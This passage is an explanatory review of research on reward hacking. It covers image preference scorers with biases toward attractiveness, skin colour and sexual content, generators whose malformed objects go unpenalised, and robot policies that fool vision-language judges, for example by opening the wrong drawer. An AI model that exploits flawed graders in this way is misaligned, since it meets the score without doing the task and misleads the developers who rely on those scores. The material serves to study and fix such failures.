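The bias probably starts with the human voters. In one study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. They tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real face. They did this even when told to judge only fidelity and quality, though the effect was larger when they were told to judge by aesthetic preference. Human votes are therefore an imperfect test of a scorer, because attractiveness can influence votes that are meant to measure only quality.

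To see how this preference affects optimised images, Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which raises the score by adjusting the generator's starting noise and leaves the generator itself unchanged. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps with HPSv2.1, a separate network's average attractiveness rating for faces from the PixArt-α generator rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the faces matched the prompt less well.

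Preference scorers can also favour happy pictures when the prompt asks for a negative emotion. Guo and colleagues edited happy pictures to show anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as they could. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for BLIP were 96%, 79% and 95%.

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores by adding a multiple of the estimated attractiveness, chosen to make the corrected score nearly independent of that estimate. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between estimated attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected score, and a generator could also exploit errors in the attractiveness estimate.

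### Gender and race

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied ReNO to pictures of people and measured what changed besides the score. With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned more than 80% of pictures of Black people into pictures that a classifier labelled White. Because these prompts did not mention race, changing the person's apparent race did not make the pictures match them better.

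The researchers also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest. For prompts that named an occupation, scores correlated with the real share of women in that job. These results support a link between the scores and the shifts under ReNO, but fine-tuning the generator's weights could have different effects.

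One explanation for the sexual content is PickScore's training data, which come from a web application where users wrote their own prompts. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), many of these prompts were sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and generators fine-tuned on PickScore made more such pictures than those tuned on HPSv2, even from innocent prompts. HPSv2's developers had used ChatGPT to clean up its prompts.

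### Who rated the pictures

The LAION aesthetic scorer has the best-documented history. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, pieced it together from public code, data, a blog post and an unlisted video. The scorer learned from three collections:

| Collection | Pictures | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 |
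| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 volunteers |

AVA photographs have about 210 ratings each on average, but most pictures in the other two collections have only one. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for the generated images. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, built the scorer alone. He chose its design and how to weight the data by looking at results and following his own taste.

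Some of the bias may come from how the scorer combines ratings. AVA's voters judged each photograph against a contest theme, and photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. The scorer treats all the ratings as one scale, so it may have learned to give gloomy subjects lower scores. It also learned only each photograph's average rating, not how much voters disagreed, and the photographs that divided them were often unconventional.

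Taylor and colleagues then scored about 330,000 artworks. In a collection of mostly modern Western paintings, the median score was 5.97 for cityscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings. Of the 214 Paris street scenes by Édouard Cortès, 208 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached the threshold, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints but nothing from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Many objects in those collections are three-dimensional, and the scorer favours flat, realistic pictures, so the result reflects both a preference for a medium and a preference for a culture.

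LAION also used the scorer to select images for its training sets. In the highest-scoring set, captions mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men and LGBTQ+ people less often.

HPSv3's data went through a stricter filter. Guo and colleagues point out that 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40, that each had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and that only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators were used for training. This filtering removes careless votes, but also pictures on which tastes differ. One would expect a model trained on such data to give unconventional pictures low scores, as HPSv3 does.

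Developers pretrained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that the LAION scorer had selected. Remedies that keep such a generator close to its starting point, such as a KL penalty, can stop it from moving further towards the scorer's preferences, but they cannot remove those it learned in pretraining.

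## Malformed objects that scorers fail to penalise (January 2026)

Preference scorers overvalue vivid colours and attractive faces, and they also barely register some flaws, such as malformed objects. In January 2026, Hong and colleagues trained one generator against several kinds of scorer, and each time it produced pictures with malformed objects, including duplicated limbs, merged bodies and impossible tennis rackets. When they tested whether scorers could tell such pictures from clean ones, most did little better than guessing.

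### Four rewards and eight measures

The generator was Janus-Pro, which can answer questions about pictures as well as make them. Hong and colleagues trained its version with 1 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- the preference scorer HPSv2, which they call HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt
- a VLM judge fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt
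- HPS and the detector together.

They tracked eight measures during training. HPS, PickScore, the LAION aesthetic scorer and DeQA mainly rate how a picture looks. The detector, the VLM judge and VQAScore check whether the picture matches the prompt. UnifiedReward, a VLM fine-tuned to give scores, rates both appearance and prompt match.

Training mostly improved the measures closest to the reward. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector's and the VLM judge's scores. Training on the detector or the VLM judge raised that scorer's score but lowered the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. Each published curve covers a single category of prompts, such as spatial relations, so the results may not hold for every category.

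The HPS run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, and Hong and colleagues plotted it only up to that point. Combining HPS with the detector gave smaller but steadier gains, apparently without the same collapse. The pictures from that run were still over-saturated, which is the usual colour bias of HPS. The detector and the VLM judge led to plain, flat scenes with the requested object in the middle.

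### Defects under every reward

The malformed objects appeared with all four rewards. For the prompt "a photo of a person right of a bear", one picture joined a human body to a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call such malformed objects a universal failure and an exploit, in which the generator raises its score without learning to draw coherent objects.

The evidence that training caused the defects is weaker, because Janus-Pro already made many malformed pictures. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 generators using a trained defect detector. The detector flagged 55% of Janus-Pro's pictures and 38% of FLUX.1-dev's. For pictures of people, the figures were 78% and 54%.

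Hong and colleagues also did not count defects before and after training. Their closest measure is faithfulness on EvalAlign, where a VLM rates how well a picture's content matches reality. The small Janus-Pro scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four rewards. Faithfulness also changed little in the 7-billion-parameter version. The four rewards seem to have mostly left the defects in place rather than adding to them, as one would expect if malformed hands have almost no effect on the rewards.

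*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) had annotators look for visible flaws in pictures from generators that grade their own output. In 300 judgments for each of two set-ups, the share of pictures flagged rose from 6.3% before training to 8.0% after it in one set-up, and from 7.3% to 11.3% in the other. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always damage objects on a large scale.

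### A test on 202 pairs

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one as clean and the other as malformed. A scorer got 1 point for scoring the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and none otherwise.

| Scorer | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
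| LAION aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| VLM judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

A scorer that ignores defects should favour the clean picture in about half the pairs, because other differences between the two pictures decide which scores higher. With 202 pairs, guessing would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 in about 95% of tests. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The aesthetic scorer and MANIQA are below it, so they tended to score the malformed picture higher on these pairs. ImageReward is well above it, so it responds to some defects or to something associated with them.

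A scorer with an accuracy near 0.5 may still be somewhat sensitive to defects. If the malformed pictures in this set also happened to be more colourful, HPS might have lowered their scores slightly for the defect and raised them again for the colour. The effect on training would be much the same, because the score would still not favour the clean picture.

The detector's ties have a different cause. It gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs because it still recognises a chair with five legs as a chair. In the other 59 pairs, it preferred the clean picture 46 times (78%), close to ArtifactReward's rate. It probably reacts to defects severe enough to make an object hard to recognise. In training, a tie gives the generator no signal favouring either picture, so the detector rarely rewards or discourages defects.

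### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It uses the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B and leaves the network's weights as they are. Only the question changes, through a procedure called automatic prompt optimization that needs about 200 labelled pictures:

1. The VLM answers a simple starting question about whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts.
2. The procedure collects the pictures that the VLM got wrong.
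3. A language model reads samples of these mistakes, describes what was wrong with the question and writes new versions.
4. The procedure rates every version and keeps the best few for the next round.

The rating in step 4 is the log-likelihood of the correct labels,

y · log p(yes) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(yes)),

where y is 1 for a malformed picture and 0 for a clean one. A question does well if it leads the VLM to give the right answer with high confidence. One of the resulting prompts asks about irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

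The reward is the share of the probability that goes to "no":

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.75. Using probabilities matters because the VLM often misses defects when it has to answer yes or no. In *MagicMirror*, Wang and colleagues found that the same VLM, without a tuned prompt, flagged only 36% of malformed pictures. Even when the VLM answers "no" for both pictures in a pair, it can give "yes" a probability of 0.3 for the malformed one and 0.1 for the clean one, so the reward still ranks them correctly.

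The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether the 202 test pairs are separate from the pictures used for tuning. The procedure picks the best of many prompts on its tuning pictures, and that prompt will score higher on those pictures than on new ones. Any overlap probably adds only a little, since a short prompt cannot encode 200 pictures. The table also omits the accuracy of the starting question, so it is unclear how much of the 0.80 comes from the tuning.

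### Effects on the trained generator

Hong and colleagues repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. They also added it to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines HPS, the detector, the VLM judge and a fourth scorer. The main evaluation used WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics.

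Each arrow in the table points from the result without ArtifactReward to the result with it. Before any training, the small model scored 0.355 for realism and 0.379 for aesthetics, and the large model scored 0.547 and 0.553.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
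| Detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| VLM judge | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism improved in all ten comparisons, and consistency with the prompt improved slightly in nine. Aesthetics fell clearly in the runs that included HPS and rose or hardly changed in the others. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour, which fits the pattern.

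GPT-4o may also rate less saturated pictures as more realistic, whether or not the objects have the right shape. But the detector runs did not have the strong colours of the HPS runs, and their realism improved by similar amounts. Faithfulness on EvalAlign also rose, from 0.757 to 0.930 for HPS with the small model and from 0.783 to 0.895 for the detector. Together, these results suggest that object shapes did improve.

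All of this evidence comes from VLMs, however, and Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators. GPT-4o is a doubtful judge of defects, since it flagged only 32% of the malformed pictures in *MagicMirror*. WISE prompts also seem to be hard to judge. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) compared many VLM judges' choices with people's. According to its supplement (2026), the judges agreed with people least often on pairs made from WISE prompts, in 47% to 66% of cases.

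Hong and colleagues also did not test whether ArtifactReward remains reliable under long training. Their training curves cover only the runs without it, so they do not show whether its score kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. A generator could raise the score by leaving out anything difficult to draw, such as hands. This risk is realistic because Wang and colleagues noticed that some generators hid hands or left out the subject altogether, so they made their benchmark check that the subject was present. The small gains in consistency on WISE suggest that Janus-Pro did not simply leave things out.

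### Why adding scores helps only in part

One of the published pairs, for the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", shows why HPS and the detector together did not solve the problem.

| | Clean picture | Malformed picture |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| Detector | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLM judge | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of the three | 1.729 | 1.736 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.755 | 0.269 |
| Sum of all four | 2.484 | 2.005 |

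The first three scorers measure different things, but none penalises the malformed picture. It therefore scores higher on their sum, by the same small margin as on HPS alone. Adding ArtifactReward to the sum reverses the order.

Combining scorers helps when their biases differ. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their combination of scorers did well because averaging weakens each scorer's own bias. They also found signs that HPSv2 and many other scorers share biases, which averaging would preserve.

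Adding a second scorer can also stop an exploit, if that scorer happens to penalise it. *Ar2Can* (2025) trained a model to plan where people should stand in a picture, rewarding it for the right number of people. The model learned to produce the same crowded layouts for every prompt. Adding HPSv3 to the reward prevented this, presumably because HPSv3 scores repetitive, crowded scenes low.

Even when the sum includes a good defect scorer, the generator can offset defects with gains in other qualities. In the example above, the gap in ArtifactReward is about 70 times as large as the gap in HPS, so the defect decides the outcome. But developers often rescale scores to a common spread before adding them. If a malformed picture is then 1 point worse on defects and 1.5 points better on colour, it wins by half a point. A larger weight on defects makes this less likely, but only a veto would rule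 it out.

### Whether newer scorers notice defects

Scorers have improved since HPSv2, but most tests measure overall preference. Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of generated pictures on which human experts largely agreed, after removing pairs that nearly all of a panel of nine VLMs had judged the same way. Some of the results were:

| Scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% |
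| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

General-purpose VLMs had overtaken the specialised preference scorers by the end of 2025. However, the VLMs did worse when both pictures came from the same generator, which is the comparison made in training. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators and on 70.4% of pairs from the same one.

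Overall preference is also a poor guide to defect detection. HPSv2 did slightly better than ImageReward in this test, but much worse on Hong and colleagues' pairs. *HPSv3++* (2026) trained the generator Qwen-Image once with a new scorer and once with HPSv3, under otherwise identical settings. Twelve annotators preferred the pictures from the version trained with the new scorer in 77.5% of comparisons, but they judged overall quality and fit to the prompt, so the result does not show whether those pictures had fewer defects.

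*MagicMirror* tested defect detection directly, on a collection in which about half the pictures were malformed.

| Model | Malformed pictures found | Flagged pictures that were malformed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 56% |
| MagicAssessor | 64% | 78% |

Random flagging would be right about half the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro found most defects mainly by flagging a lot of pictures. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, probably because it tends to label pictures as normal. MagicAssessor had the best balance. It is a Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Wang and colleagues trained on about 340,000 pictures with human labels for each kind of defect. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

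### Penalties for part of a picture

A single score for a whole picture doesn't show the generator which part was wrong, and a good composition can outweigh a bad hand. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose-to-Generate*, therefore penalise only the malformed region. Their detector, ARGUS, is a VLM trained to draw boxes around defects. The reward at position (h, w) in the picture is

R(h, w) = R_base − λ · M(h, w),

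where R_base is an ordinary score for the whole picture, λ sets the size of the penalty, and M is close to 1 inside a box and fades to 0 outside it.

The method compares four pictures for the same prompt, position by position. This makes sense only if the same object is in the same place in all four. The pictures therefore share their early denoising steps, which fix the layout, and random noise enters only later. With the shared steps, matching patches were 1.8 pixels apart on average, compared with more than 15 when noise entered throughout. Without them, most of the improvement on Li and colleagues' own benchmark disappeared.

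In a blind study of 300 pairs, experts preferred FLUX.1-dev trained with the located penalties to the original in 82.5% of cases. The model given ordinary training, with one score per picture, won only 42.1%. A separate detector for malformed people found no defects in 42.2% of the original model's pictures, 44.5% after ordinary training and 74.8% after training with the located penalties. The small change under ordinary training is consistent with the Janus-Pro result.

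Some of the other numbers in *Diagnose-to-Generate* cannot be correct. The scores for the original FLUX.1-dev on the paper's new benchmark are identical to those in *MagicMirror*, which used different prompts and a different detector. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro imply about 770 false alarms on a test set with only 198 clean pictures. The human study does not depend on these numbers, but another group should repeat it before developers rely on the size of the gain.

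## Vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour (2026)

A cosine reward computed from a single image cannot show whether a drawer was already open when the robot reached it. By 2026, many researchers who train robots had started using VLM judges, which assess from a video of the whole attempt whether the robot succeeded or how far it got.

With VLM judges, robots learned tasks on which similarity rewards had failed, but their policies still exploited shortcuts. They earned rewards for picking up a part without fitting it, for holding the gripper where it seemed to grasp something, and for opening the wrong drawer.

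### Grading failures as well as successes

In January 2026, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, introduced two VLM judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each grades the final state of an attempt from 1 to 5:

- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
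- 4: one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: the task is complete.

The researchers chose grades after a test on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores did almost as well as policies trained on the true outcome, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no verdict did much worse.

The main difficulty was a shortage of failures. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and a judge could fit those by always giving a score of 5. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successful recordings into examples of failure in two ways.

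The first, counterfactual relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A small language model then writes one instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejects inconsistent sets. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf would get partial credit, and an instruction to clean the pot would get none.

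The second method, clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. The researchers also added RoboArena, a set of recordings in which people scored the progress of robots that succeeded or failed on their own. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, on a total of 45,072 graded examples.

Training on the artificial failures made the smaller judge much more accurate. With all the data, its grades were off by 0.85 on average. Leaving out the clipped videos raised the error to 1.08, and leaving out both kinds of artificial failure raised it to 1.45. The error on RoboArena stayed near 0.8 throughout. Real failures from one type of robot were therefore enough to train the judge for that robot, but not for others.

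For the benchmark, human annotators checked 2,831 examples, and 22 models graded them. The table shows the average distance from the correct grade for some of the models.

| Model | All recordings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
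| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the model helped create and check the artificial examples, and the annotators saw its reasoning when deciding whether to accept a grade. On RoboArena, where people gave the grades, Qwen3-VL 8B did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

The average error also weights grades that are too high and too low equally, although false positives usually do more harm in training.

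### Full marks for an object in mid-air

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data to estimate progress, among other things. Lee and colleagues show three of its errors on real recordings. It gave 5 out of 5 for pulling out a drawer when the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer was still closed. It gave only 2 to another attempt in which the drawer did open. When the task was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, it gave full marks although the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

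When the researchers asked for a detailed description of each video, the model named the objects correctly but misdescribed the decisive moment. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. For the monkey, it described the robot lowering the toy onto the cloth. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in what usually happens in such a task. If so, a failed attempt that begins like a successful one can earn the reward for completing the task.

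They then trained a real robot arm on both tasks, using grades from each judge or a person's verdict as the reward, and tested each policy 20 times.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |

Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but the gap between the two judges on the monkey task is large. The two judges also rank in the same order on the benchmark. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of policies trained on its grades, and concluded that accuracy is a good guide to usefulness.

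That correlation comes mainly from comparing versions of the same judge at different stages of its training, so it includes some very inaccurate ones. It is good evidence that a poor judge trains poor policies, but weaker evidence about which of two fairly accurate judges a policy will exploit.

### Perceived and true success

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, March 2026) used a harder test. Robots started with random movements and had no demonstrations, success labels or other rewards, so they could learn only from the judge. The test covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot.

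Their own judge, SOLE-R1, is also a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the goal, the first frame, the latest frames and its previous estimate. It briefly describes what has changed and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100, which is rescaled to produce the reward.

Failures were again central to the training data. In simulation, the researchers inserted random movements into expert demonstrations and calculated progress from a weighted distance,

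(1 − β) · (gripper to object) + β · (object to goal),

where a smaller distance means more progress. For real videos, they used elapsed time as the measure of progress and played some stretches backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

Robots trained on SOLE-R1's scores succeeded in at least half of their attempts on 24 of the 40 tasks. They reached that level on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3. Most of the specialised judges that score without written reasoning, including RoboReward, led to almost no success outside one of the simulators.

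To find out why training failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress score the judge gave during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the same measure computed from the simulator's own reward. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has hacked the reward. If both are low, the judge correctly scored the attempts as failures, but its scores gave the policy too little to learn from.

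GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed in the first way. They mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp, and the policies learned to position the gripper, objects and wrist camera to produce those views. SOLE-R1 mostly failed in the second way, with robots hovering near an object or repeatedly tapping a handle while the score stayed low.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure a main cause.

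| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not determine an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for nearness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

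The first three rows of the table list SOLE-R1's recurring errors. SOLE-R1 doesn't reward progress when a latch releases between two of the frames it receives. When the gripper blocks the view, it tends to give a low score, which prevents some reward hacking but also withholds reward from attempts that are nearly right.

In the third error, a familiar shortcut, SOLE-R1 sometimes gives credit when the gripper is near a handle it has not pulled, or when an object is lined up with an opening it has not entered. The training labels probably encourage this, since the distance formula counts a gripper's approach as progress. These scores usually stay moderate, whereas the general-purpose models scored such cases as fully complete. But the robot receives the score at every step, so it can still accumulate a substantial reward by waiting beside a handle.

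Low perceived success does not prove that a judge is hard to fool. A policy that receives almost no useful reward explores little, so it may never reach the situations the judge would misread. SOLE-R1's many successes are better evidence, because those policies optimised the score strongly and completed the task.

Removing the written reasoning from the training data made the scores flatter and noisier, and more robots failed for lack of a signal. Removing the genuine failures from simulation substantially increased reward hacking, even though the training set still contained reversed videos. A reversed success contains only states that lead to success, while a random movement can leave the gripper beside an object it has failed to grasp. Removing general exercises in spatial reasoning and image comparison also increased reward hacking.

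### Stricter verdicts

Another approach leaves the VLM unchanged but makes it harder for a policy to get a positive verdict. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026) first documents a failure on Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. In five training runs, a policy learned from Qwen3-VL's yes-or-no verdicts, and its predicted reward rose while its true success stayed at zero. The VLM often answered "yes" once the robot had picked up the nut, so the policy had no incentive to place it on the peg.

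The remedy, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction before the policy starts to learn. It needs a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task, with a label for every moment at which the task is complete. The procedure cuts each demonstration off after every frame, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second VLM then looks at examples the judge got wrong and rewrites the instruction. The new version replaces the old one if it improves

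true negative rate + λ · true positive rate, with λ = 0.01.

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. With λ at 0.01, raising the true positive rate from 0% to 100% counts only as much as raising the true negative rate by one percentage point.

On a task of picking up a can and placing it in a bin, the judge accepted all the finished clips under the original instruction but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a total of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a total of 1.007.

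An instruction that always produces the answer "no" would score 1.000, only slightly less. Searches that find such an instruction rarely go on to find a better one, so Demo2Reward runs ten searches of 100 steps each, with two different VLMs writing the instructions, and keeps the best result.

The chosen instructions describe the objects in more detail and state what counts as success, for example that a mug must be fully under the coffee machine. Some describe the scene incorrectly but work well with the judge. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because of how the gripper looks next to it.

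On four tasks from the Meta-World simulator, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% over the best of the other VLM rewards. On one of them, pushing a mug, it did nearly as well as training with the true outcome. RoboReward, one of the other rewards, produced no meaningful success on any of the four. A real robot trained with Demo2Reward also learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about equal to that of a robot trained with a hand-written success test.

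However, all the clips in the search come from successful demonstrations, so they show every stage of doing the task properly but none of the odd positions that a policy can reach by trial and error. A false positive rate of zero on three demonstrations therefore does not guarantee a rate of zero during training. The better policies are more convincing evidence that the new instructions removed the errors easiest for a policy to reach.

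Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, control strictness with a number instead of a sentence. Their robot policy practises inside a video model that predicts what the cameras would show, and a VLM labels each imagined attempt. An attempt counts as a success only if

P("yes" | video, instruction) > α.

The policy then learns from the successes alone. An attempt with a probability of 0.7 passes when the threshold α is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9, so raising α removes doubtful cases but leaves fewer examples. The off-the-shelf VLM was still too inaccurate, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on real attempts with success labels.

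A threshold can remove only the errors that the judge makes with less confidence than it has in real successes. When its confidence is the same for both, raising the threshold α rejects successes along with failures.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Such confident errors are the subject of the most detailed study of hacked robot judges so far, published in October 2026. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested three visual scorers:

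- Robometer, a VLM judge with 4 billion parameters, which estimates the probability of success from eight frames.
- RoboReward 8B, whose grade they rescaled to a number between 0 and 1.
- LIV, an older scorer that compares the final frame with the instruction, much like CLIP.

In the first of two simulated tasks, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. In the second, it had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red.

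Luo and colleagues used object positions in the simulator, which the scorers never received, to classify each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure meant that the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. For comparison, they repeated the training with the simulator's own measure of completion as the reward.

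The robot policies were diffusion policies, which turn noise into short sequences of movements, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. In the main experiments, a policy-gradient method called PPO adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that removes the noise. The researchers also tested the trained policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, running 120 trials for each reward.

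| Reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23% | 26% | – | – |
| True completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Training with either judge raised the robot's success rate but also made it much more likely to open the wrong drawer, which the success rate alone would not have shown. In control runs, the same procedure with the true outcome in place of the judge hardly changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures, which rules out the task and the training method as the cause. On the real robot, the gap between the Robometer and completion policies was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25.

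The result was worse with stronger optimisation. In a second set of experiments, the policy stayed fixed and a small selector learned which of 24 noise sequences to start it from. With GRPO and Robometer, one selector's wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and its successes fell from 12 to 4. A selector trained on true completion reached 54 successes.

LIV caused a similar decline in the stacking task. In all four runs, selectors trained on LIV stacked the blue decoy more often and the red cube less often. They showed no such effect with the drawers. The wrong-object rate rose clearly in 11 of the 29 combinations of task, decoy, scorer and training run.

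### What the judges responded to

To find out what Robometer was rewarding, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score for a successful attempt fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the score did depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake. The policies were exploiting a reward for the sight of a drawer opening, and the score depended little on which drawer it was.

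RoboReward's training included instructions about objects that the robot did not handle, and opening the wrong drawer should earn a 1 under its rubric. But it gave such attempts an average of about 4.8, the same as successes. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. Many of RoboReward's relabelled examples were probably easier than that, since a judge can reject "clean the pot" without working out which of two similar objects the robot moved.

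In the stacking task, Robometer scored a stack higher when the cube came from one particular starting position, whichever cube it was. With the near-red decoy, starting position affected the score more than whether the right cube was stacked. When the decoy was in the favoured position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes were swapped, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%, so a developer who tested only that arrangement would have thought the judge reliable.

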